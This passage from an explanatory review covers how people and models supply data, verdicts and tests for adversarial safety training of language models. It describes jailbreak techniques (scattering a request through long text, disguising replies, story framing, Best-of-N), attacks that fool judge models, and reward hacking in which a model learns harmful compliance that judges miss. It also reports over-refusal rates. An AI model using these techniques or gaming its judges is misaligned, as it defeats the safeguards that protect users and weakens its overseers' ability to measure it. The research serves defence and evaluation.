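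1. The developers write a "constitution", which is a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The harmless list includes explaining school chemistry, for example, and the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for every item on both lists.
3. Programs and models make more versions by translating, paraphrasing and applying known jailbreaking techniques.
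4. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks writes further attacks.
5. The developers train one classifier on requests and another on replies, adding harmless examples that outside contractors supplied.
6. People try to break the finished system.

Each example's label comes from the item the model was writing about, much as a class-conditional GAN's picture is labelled with the requested class, so nobody has to label the examples one at a time. The procedure is also simpler than joint training because the model that writes the attacks follows instructions and does not learn from its successes.

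For the human test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

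That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict to use. For a later version, the developers expanded the list of harmless content, among other changes. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, this later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. However, the human testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the strict version, so the later one had not yet been through the same testing.

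Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came closer to combining them. Further testing of the earlier design had shown that attackers could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the chatbot disguise its reply so that nobody could understand it without the request. The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads the reply together with the request. To reduce computation, they later added a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the chatbot has already computed. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

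In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Human attempts | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
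| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

People tested the last system for about 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Its failure rate was the lowest of the four, but that rate is based on a single failure in 198,000 attempts. The earlier design's rate would produce about 3.7 failures in that many attempts, and there would be roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The evidence that the last system uses less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

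Any such test may miss a universal jailbreak. None of the paid testers found one for the third system, but experts working outside that programme did, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools.

### What people still supply

The table lists the human contributions to the systems from 2025 and 2026, along with the parts that models or programs have taken over.

| System | Harmful goals and starting data | Standard for verdicts | Harmless examples | Final test |
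|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Requests from an existing collection | An existing safety classifier | Requests from the same collection | Standard tests and automated attacks |
| Paulus and colleagues | Requests from an existing collection | Researchers' instructions to the judge | Requests from the same collection | Standard tests and automated attacks |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Requests from an existing collection | Researchers' rubrics and extra rules | Requests from another collection | Standard tests |
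| Padmakumar and colleagues | Short descriptions, which a model expands | Rubrics from a model | None, since no target trains | A judge model and preset detectors |
| Sharma and colleagues | Developers' rules, which a model expands | The same rules | Examples from a model and from contractors | Human attackers, with a model grading the answers |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Developers' rules, which a model expands | The same rules | Examples from a model | Human attackers, with a model grading the answers |

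Models now do most of the writing. They can turn a sentence describing a goal into thousands of examples, and Padmakumar and colleagues also had a model write the rubrics. In all of these systems, people still choose which kinds of harm to prevent. A model can write harmless examples too, but people have to specify which subjects the examples should cover. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting needless refusals.

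Automatic tests are easy to repeat and are enough to compare two training methods on known kinds of attack. Human testers can also find faults in parts of the system that nobody meant to test. One apparent universal jailbreak reported to Sharma and colleagues came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through each time the classifier flagged a harmful reply. In many of the other high-scoring reports, testers exploited the model that graded the answers, for example by getting the chatbot to write very long replies that happened to match many items on the rubric.

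## Can a judge model replace human verdicts?

A judge model can give most of the verdicts in training and testing, because most replies are easy to classify. It is much less reliable on borderline replies, and how these are classified can determine the attack success rate. People still need to check a sample of the verdicts, including some of the replies that the judge passed as safe.

### Speed, cost and ordinary accuracy

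Reinforcement learning needs more verdicts than people could give. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of judge models that mark mathematics answers, each training run had 76,800 answers (300 steps with 256 answers each). At one minute per answer, a person would need 1,280 hours to mark one run. A small judge model can run on one graphics processor, with no fee per verdict.

Some judges also agree closely with people on ordinary test sets. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. The best judge matched the majority human label 90% of the time. It was a classifier trained for this purpose by the makers of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The other three were small general-purpose language models that Gao simply instructed to act as judges, and they matched the majority label 57%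 to 77% of the time.

A larger comparison gave better results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions, scores the reply on each and combines the scores, weighted by importance. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 replies in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second.

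The second set contained no outright refusals, so JADES could not raise its score by getting the easiest cases right. But only 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JADES did much better. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 77 replies as successful attacks and that people agreed on 67 of them.

### The March 2026 audit

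*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did little better than guessing on replies to adversarial attacks. The researchers randomly chose 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench's test set and sent them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both unaltered and using four automatic attack methods. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the researchers kept only those above 0.5.

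People then rated these replies from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance. Replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The raters considered whether the model had complied, regardless of whether the instructions it gave would work. The researchers rated 2,370 replies, and workers from a labelling company rated another 4,272. The workers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful.

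The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used a subset of 2,746 replies with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies of individual judges included 51%, 54% and 59%.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the replies. For unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The same classifier had matched human verdicts 90% of the time in Gao's test.

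The researchers calculated how often JailJudge gave a harmful reply a higher score than a harmless one. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, it did so between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, while random scores would give 50%. This measure doesn't depend on any cutoff between "harmless" and "harmful", so a badly chosen cutoff doesn't explain the errors.

### How much the audit proves

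These accuracies were measured on hard cases, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply as harmful. That removed most plain refusals, which judges recognise easily. StrongREJECT had misclassified all the harmless replies that remained, so other judges were more likely than usual to misclassify them too.

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 replies, correctly classifies 900 plain refusals, and guesses on the other 100, which are difficult. It would be right about 95% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on the difficult replies. High accuracy on an ordinary test set is therefore compatible with the audit's results. The difficult replies matter because a few dozen wrong flags can make up most of an attack's apparent successes.

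The audit could not measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT had missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed. Some of the apparent errors may also come from judge models and human raters applying different criteria. Mu points out that a reply can contain harmful language without doing what the user asked. A classifier designed to detect unsafe language might reasonably flag a reply that a person rating compliance would not.

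The paper also appears to swap the percentages of harmful and harmless replies. It gives counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but describes them as 78% and 22% of the total, when 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. It also states that the number of replies falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. If so, ratings of 3 to 5 can make up at most 60% of the replies, which rules out 78% being harmful.

If the counts are right, people judged that nearly four out of five of the replies StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless. In Mu's second set, 22% of the replies were also successful attacks, yet about 87% of JADES's flags were correct. JADES may be a better judge, but its task was also easier, because the replies came from one model and nobody had selected them for having fooled another judge. Testing JADES on the audit's replies would help separate the two explanations.

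### Correcting an attack success rate

The audit corrects for wrong flags by using the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

If a judge model gives a success rate of 90% and its precision is 0.22, the corrected rate is 0.90 × 0.22, or about 20%.

The judge's precision has to be measured on replies to the attack being scored, because some attacks collect wrong flags faster than others. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one reply in a batch of 1,000 harmless ones. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction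 and the lowest afterwards.

The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 0.22, the chance that ten independent flags are all wrong is 0.78^10, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 92%. The real chance is probably lower, because replies to the same request often have similar features, and a judge that is wrong about one may well be wrong about the others.

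The correction also ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. Accounting for them requires the judge's recall, the share of harmful replies that it flags. Since the number of correct flags equals both the flagged replies times precision and the harmful replies times recall,

actual success rate = reported success rate × precision / recall

Gao's test shows why recall matters. His figures imply that about 270 of the 596 replies, or 45%, were harmful. The table shows the success rate each judge would have reported for these replies, before and after correcting for precision.

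| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Corrected for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which flags too many replies but misses few harmful ones. For the other three, it moves the rate further from 45%, because they mainly err by missing harmful replies. Estimating recall requires people to label some of the replies that the judge did not flag. The audit's researchers had avoided this because most such replies are harmless.

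### When judges agree with one another

Using several judges is cheaper than asking people, but it only helps if the judges make different mistakes. The audit measured their agreement with a score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly their votes split:

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful, and any term in which p or 1 − p is zero counts as zero. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores about 0.19 and an even split scores 0.

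For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The researchers also checked how often each judge was right on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. Three of the judges were right on only 17%, 23% and 30% of such replies, far below their overall accuracies. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, their accuracy on these replies would have been about the same as their overall accuracy. Averaging the judges' scores did not clearly bring them closer to the human ratings either.

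*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used three judges to study attacks that continue over several turns of a conversation. An attacker model tried to get Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to carry out five harmful tasks, with up to ten attempts at each. The same three models were also the judges, and scored every reply from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if the middle score was at least 4. This happened in four of the 15 conversations, and all three judges gave at least a 4 each time.

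The judge models mostly disagreed about whether a refusal that acknowledged the topic or offered an alternative should get a 1 or a 2. Such disagreements don't affect the success rate. Owiredu-Ashley argues that taking the middle score prevented false verdicts, but the study had no human labels, so it measured only agreement between judges. It also had only one conversation for each task and model, too few to show whether models judge their own replies more leniently.

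The study found another problem that no judge could fix. The attacker model sometimes refused to write an attack, and in longer preliminary conversations it gradually became polite and stopped pursuing its task. A target can therefore look resistant because it was never really attacked, so someone has to read some of the attacks as well as the replies.

### Harmful replies that judges miss

Many of the audit's problems came from judges that flagged harmless replies, but small judges can also miss harmful ones. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. On one set of 900 replies, Llama-3.1-8B never chose "compliance", while a larger reference model chose it 128 times. The two models still agreed on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals.

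Small judges mostly labelled the missing cases "evasion". Some of the attacks ask for harmful information as part of a story or a historical account, and the judges seem to have based their labels on this framing instead of the information. Developers can detect the problem simply by counting how often a judge uses each category. Hundreds of evasions and no compliance would be a good reason to read the evasions.

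The reference model also missed some cases. Four people labelled samples of the replies without seeing any model's verdict. After adjusting for how the samples were chosen, Bin Safi estimated that 27% of the replies in one set and 28% in another complied with the harmful request. The reference model's figures were about 17% and 15%. These estimates are rough, because each sample had fewer than 100 usable labels and the people had a more detailed list of categories than the model.

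An attacker can also mislead a judge without making the reply less harmful. Gao took replies that a judge had correctly flagged and added harmless framing without changing the harmful text. At least one kind of framing reversed between 57% and 100% of the verdicts from the three general-purpose models, compared with 3% for the HarmBench classifier. But an attack that used the classifier's parameters reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the altered replies and, after discussing five disagreements, concluded that all 80 still contained the harmful content.

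*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RobustJudge, a program that tests judge models against 15 ways of misleading them. The judges rate the quality of translations, summaries, code and answers to questions, so RobustJudge doesn't measure how well they detect harm. Each test starts with an answer that has known defects, and the attack adds text to the answer or rewrites it to get a better verdict.

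The strongest attack, a combination of simpler ones, succeeded about 95% of the time on translations when the judge scored one answer at a time. An attack counted as a success if it raised the score at all beyond the measured improvement in quality. When the judge had to choose between the defective answer and a good one, the attack succeeded 51% of the time. This is a point in favour of comparing pairs of replies, as Paulus and colleagues did in training, although 51% is still a poor result for the judge.

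More capable models were not consistently harder to mislead. Across seven attacks, GPT-5 gave a higher score 83% of the time, though the increases were usually small. The wording of the judge's instructions strongly affected how often attacks succeeded. One attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time with one set of instructions and 96.25% with another. Li and colleagues reduced the success rate to 14.17% by improving the instructions one part at a time.

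None of the eight defences tested was best at both stopping attacks and preserving normal judging. Splitting the text into unusual pieces before it reached the judge stopped the most attacks, cutting the success rate on translations from about 60% to 17%, but it kept only 30% of the judge's normal performance. Using another language model to screen answers for manipulation reduced successful attacks to 27%, but that model accepted only two-thirds of ordinary answers.

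### Training against a flawed judge

A wrong verdict in a test distorts one measurement, but in training it also changes the model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

A judge model's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but its bias persists because it repeatedly rewards the same feature, such as length or flattery. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the biased part of the score instead of true quality.

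Suppose a target in attacker-defender training answers the same harmful request four times. It gives one openly harmful reply, two refusals, and one harmful reply inside a story. If the judge misses the harm in the story, the target receives the same reward for it as for a refusal. Training then makes both the refusals and the harmful story more likely. The measured attack success rate may fall even as the target learns to comply in a way the judge can't detect.

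A judge may also flag harmless replies because they contain alarming words. The attacker is then rewarded for eliciting those words, and the target learns to avoid them even in useful answers. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) found attackers that had been rewarded without any confirmed violation of the rules they were meant to break. Possible causes included judge errors, an unavailable safety filter, and correct refusals that the program had scored as successes.

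An attacker may also change the request. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes attackers that got high scores for harmful replies unrelated to the original goal, and proposes giving no reward unless the attack stays close to that goal. *CHASE* (2026) describes a related problem, "intent drift", in which the attacker removes the harmful part of a request to avoid a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against this by multiplying the scores for a prompt's different qualities, so a fluent prompt that abandons the assigned request scores close to zero.

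A judge's rare errors may do little harm unless the model triggers them often enough to learn from them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the researchers made a judge accept any mathematics answer that was not in the standard box, even if it was wrong. The model began exploiting this fault after 150 training steps, by which time the judge had accepted about 300 such answers, less than 1% of all the answers the model had written. In another run, the researchers did not seed the model with such answers. It produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the fault.

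*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests checking for such problems every 20 training steps by having a stronger judge score the same replies. If the training judge's scores keep rising but the stronger judge's do not, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and the audit found that different judges often make the same mistakes. A person could read a few dozen replies at each check, concentrating on those that both judges scored highly.

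### Better judges and human checks

A detailed rubric often makes a judge more accurate. In Mu's comparison, the two best methods, JADES and StrongReject, both score separate aspects of a reply. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of the set without refusals, but only 65% of the attacks it labelled successful were. All the methods that need a general language model used the same one, so the difference came from the judging method. However, the teams that developed JADES and JailMeter, another of the six methods, also created the two test sets, and both are in English.

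Rubrics can introduce their own loopholes. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor answers that earned full marks under rubrics written by a language model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to fool the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

Developers can also adjust a judge's instructions until its verdicts match human labels, but they need new examples to test the result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge whose task was unrelated to safety agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases that researchers had used to tune it, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

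Another option is to test models only on requests whose replies are easy to judge. In the audit, the judges' average accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests where they had done best, compared with an average for all 100 requests that the paper gives as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. Some of the improvement comes from measuring accuracy with the same judges used to choose the requests. Such a test might also leave out subtle kinds of harm, which are harder to judge but may be just as important.

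Checking a random sample by hand is more reliable and takes little work. If people label 100 flagged replies and find 22 harmful, the judge's precision is probably between about 14% and 30%. That range is narrow enough to show that a reported success rate of 90% is far too high.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a larger check in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. Their automatic system scores each reply for compliance, relevance and amount of harmful information, and flags an attack as successful only if all three scores are high enough. Members of the team labelled 600 replies, including many that the system had not flagged. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the 600. Reviewers from the team, who were not shown the earlier verdicts, then checked every reply on which the system and the human labels disagreed.

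The system agreed with the final labels 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones (33% in biology). Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have missed some jailbreaks but argue that this does not affect comparisons between models, because the error rates were similar.

The missed successes matter more for their main measure. They call a jailbreak universal if the system flags it as successful on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject area. At the measured error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of the requests would be recorded as working on only about 69%, so it would usually miss the cutoff. A model may therefore have universal jailbreaks even if the system finds none, and people would need to read the replies to the attacks that came close.

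## How reliable are the human labels themselves?

Human labels are reliable for clear pictures that people have time to look at, but much less reliable for safety judgements and long technical answers. Some of the unreliability is error, which more time, money or help can reduce. The rest is disagreement between people who have understood the question, which a majority vote hides but does not settle.

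### Images altered to mislead people

If the correct label is whatever people say it is, no attack can make people wrong. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by treating the label of the unaltered photograph as correct and testing whether an attack could move people's answers away from it.

Their program attacked ten ImageNet classifiers at once, because a perturbation that fools many models is more likely to fool another. Each classifier had an extra first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does. The program changed colour values by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so people could see the changes.

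Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some pictures were unaltered, some had a perturbation towards the other class, and some had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down perturbation adds as much noise but no longer lines up with the picture, so it shows how much of any effect comes from poorer image quality alone. The table gives the number of people who were less accurate on pictures with the upright perturbation than on each of the other two kinds.

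| Pictures | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

If the attack had no effect, about half the people would do worse by chance. Averaged over all trials, the difference from the upside-down control was clear for the pets and vegetables but borderline for the spiders and snakes. In another test, neither answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target more often than chance in all three image groups, mainly when they answered quickly.

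Elsayed and colleagues report that the changes generally did not mislead people who could take their time. Their evidence is thin, consisting of their own inspection and an email survey of 13 participants. But labellers normally have seconds, not milliseconds, to look at an image, so the experiment gives little reason to distrust the labels used in adversarial training. An attack that worked on unhurried people would be much harder to study because, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, researchers would need something better than human labels to establish what the picture really showed.

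### Guessing the machine's wrong answer

People can often tell which wrong answer a classifier gave. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told participants that a machine had named some pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the names. The first experiment used 48 computer-generated patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Choosing between the machine's label and a random one, people picked the machine's 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

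Seven more experiments varied the task and the images. About 200 people took part in each, except the one with three-dimensional objects, which had 400.

| Task | People who matched the machine more often than chance | Images where people matched it more often than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
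| Patterns, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 79% |
| Patterns, "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Images resembling television static | 81% | 100% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | 87% | 100% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 83% | 78% |

These figures count even a small margin over chance, so they show that the ability is common but not how strong it is. The participants chose from a list, and for the digits the list left out the original answer. The noise was also visible, so the results do not cover the small perturbations used in most adversarial training. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda picture, where the changes are tiny.

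Their explanation is that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to choose a label from its list, so it cannot make this distinction. "Bagel" is then a reasonable answer for the golden blob, given the options, although "no object" would be a better one. By contrast, when a classifier labels an orange "power drill" because of its surface texture, the label isn't arbitrary, but it is still wrong, since a person who correctly guesses the classifier's label also knows that the object is an orange.

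People asked "What is this?" agreed with the machine about as often as people asked to guess its answer, because both groups had to choose one of the 48 labels. If developers don't offer a "none of these" option, labellers may therefore confirm a machine's label that they would otherwise reject.

### Training on the spread of answers

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, kept every answer that labellers gave to a picture, not just the most common one. They collected 511,400 answers for the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, about 51 for each picture, and used the percentages as labels. A label of this kind, which divides the probability between several classes, is called a soft label. The loss for one picture is

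loss = − Σ p_people(c) · log p_model(c)

where the sum covers all the classes c, p_people(c) is the share of people who chose class c, and p_model(c) is the model's probability for it.

Suppose 60% of people call a blurred animal a cat and 40% call it a dog. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01 under the single label "cat", but about 1.85 under a soft label that records the 60/40 split. The loss under the soft label is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model also gives 60% and 40%. Training on soft labels therefore penalises a model for being certain about pictures that people disagree on.

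Peterson and colleagues trained eight networks on ordinary labels. They then trained two copies of each network further on the test pictures, one with ordinary labels and the other with the soft labels, always holding some pictures back. To measure robustness, they attacked the networks with the one-step method, changing colour values by at most 4 out of 255.

Soft labels raised robust accuracy for five of the eight networks, left one unchanged and lowered it for two. The changes ranged from a drop of three percentage points to a gain of twelve, and average robust accuracy rose from about 21% to 24.5%. The loss under attack roughly halved, but this partly reflects lower confidence. In a related experiment, networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong, which reduces the loss without improving accuracy.

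Against the many-step attack, projected gradient descent, accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with soft ones. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the loss rose more slowly with soft labels, so an attacker had to work harder. Even so, with accuracy at 1%, soft labels are no substitute for adversarial training. Soft labels helped more clearly on unaltered pictures from other sources. Networks trained from scratch on soft labels correctly classified 51.4% of an unfamiliar set of photographs, compared with 49.4% for ordinary labels.

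*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same answers to score how uncertain each CIFAR-10 test label is. More than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1, so the single recorded label usually represents people's answers well. But as classifiers became more accurate, their remaining errors tended to fall on the more uncertain pictures. The last few percentage points of accuracy on such a test may therefore depend as much on how the test's makers labelled doubtful pictures as on the classifier.

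### Disagreement about what is safe

Careful readers can still disagree about whether a text is safe, because they have different views of what is harmful. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured this in *DICES Dataset*, using 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They had 123 people in the United States, of various ages and ethnic groups, each rate every conversation. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy. A rating counted as unsafe if the person answered "yes" to any of them.

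After removing 19 people for low-quality work, the researchers had 104 ratings of each conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the label.

The expert label and the majority vote differed for 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Using the experts' labels instead of the majority's to decide whether each attack on the chatbot had worked would raise the attack success rate by 26 percentage points. A judge model that always matched the majority would agree with the experts on only 66% of the conversations.

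When experts and the crowd disagree, it isn't obvious whose label is better. The experts write the rating guidelines and may recognise dangers that most people miss. They may also be applying a company's rules where ordinary users see no harm. More ratings from the same crowd would not settle whose labels the model should learn.

Agreement within racial and ethnic groups also varied. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a standard measure of consistency between raters. On two other measures, including the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Each group had only 13 to 25 people. The results describe agreement within each group, so they do not show that one group is stricter than another.

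Most labelling projects use only three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. Suppose that 60% of all possible raters would call a conversation safe and 40% would call it unsafe. Most members of a random panel of three would call it unsafe about 35% of the time, and most members of a panel of five about 32%. The label would look as definite as any other, although different raters could easily have reversed it.

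Some disagreement between labellers should be discarded, but Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of opinion from the effects of carelessness, badly designed questions and unclear conversations. For example, they treated giving every conversation the same rating as a sign of poor work. This is probably a good sign of inattention, but using it to exclude labellers could also remove someone with an unusually tolerant view.

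### What careful labels cost

Simple labels are cheap even in large numbers. Peterson and colleagues paid people $1.50 to label 200 small pictures, which took 15 minutes on average. That is less than a cent per answer, or about 38 cents for all 51 answers to a picture. At the same rate, soft labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would cost about $19,000 in pay. Most of the uncertainty was in about 30% of the pictures, so developers could save money by collecting a few answers for each picture and asking more people only when those answers differ.

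Safety ratings take much longer. Raters in the DICES study took a median of two minutes per conversation, so rating all 350 would take one person nearly 12 hours. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 15% of their raters, some of them for working suspiciously fast. Peterson and colleagues, whose task took a quarter of an hour, used easy pictures as attention checks and excluded only 0.5% of theirs. The two studies used different exclusion criteria and neither tested for fatigue, but long, repetitive work is a plausible reason for some of the difference.

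Reading hostile or graphic material can also distress labellers, and a label's price and accuracy don't reflect this. Aroyo and colleagues told labellers before they signed up that the conversations were adversarial. Automating the easy verdicts would give labellers less to read, but a larger share of it could be disturbing.

### Answers that are hard to check

Some answers are too long or technical for labellers to judge reliably, even without time pressure. Training on their ratings then rewards the mistakes they miss, such as bugs in code that a chatbot writes.

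McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe OpenAI's attempt to help reviewers with a critic model, which reads a question and an answer and writes comments on possible mistakes. The critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the same GPT-4 family as the version of ChatGPT that had written the code. Most of its training data came from bugs that people had planted on purpose:

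1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly.
3. The critic writes several reviews of the altered code, and the contractor ranks them alongside the contractor's own description of the bug.
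4. The researchers train a reward model to predict these rankings, then use reinforcement learning to make the critic write reviews that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the finished critic reviews an answer, a search program compares 28 possible reviews and selects one that balances the reward model's score against the number of problems listed.

The second step makes the contractor a human adversary, and McAleese and colleagues found that this made the bugs noticeably subtler. Planting bugs also makes the ranking easier, since the contractor knows at least one real fault that a good review should mention. People agreed more about the quality of reviews when given a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although the researchers used GPT-4 instead of people for that comparison.

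In the main test, experienced contractors reviewed code with or without the critic's comments. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the unaided contractors. On code with natural errors, raters preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They think some people could outperform the models, but these contractors came from the same pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data.

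CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false or trivial points than CriticGPT alone. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT missed was likely to stay missed.

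The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person checked the answer with the critic's comments. In 24% of these cases, the second person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without the critic, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so they don't show that the critic makes a reviewer four times as good at finding errors. They do show that it can direct people to answers worth checking again.

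McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with the critic's help produce a better chatbot. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which training might then amplify. The code in their study was also short, and the critic is now so old that its results are little guide to how well current models would do the same job.

A more basic difficulty is that people already knew about every bug in the main tests, because a contractor had planted it or an earlier reviewer had found it. The tests therefore show only that a critic can help with errors at least one person could recognise. For errors nobody would recognise unaided, researchers need another way to establish the right answer, such as running the code or waiting for the fault to cause a failure.

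## What do people correct after adversarial training?

After adversarial training, people mainly correct failures that the training attacks did not expose. The model may have learned to recognise those particular attacks, it may refuse harmless requests, or it may have a fault that none of the attacks triggered. AI agents can now find effective repairs for several well-known failures, but somebody first has to identify the failure and choose a way to measure it.

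### Learning to resist one set of attacks

Training rewards a model for handling the attacks it receives, so the model can learn a shortcut from anything those attacks have in common. In label leaking, an example from image recognition, the network learned to use the pattern of the attack itself.

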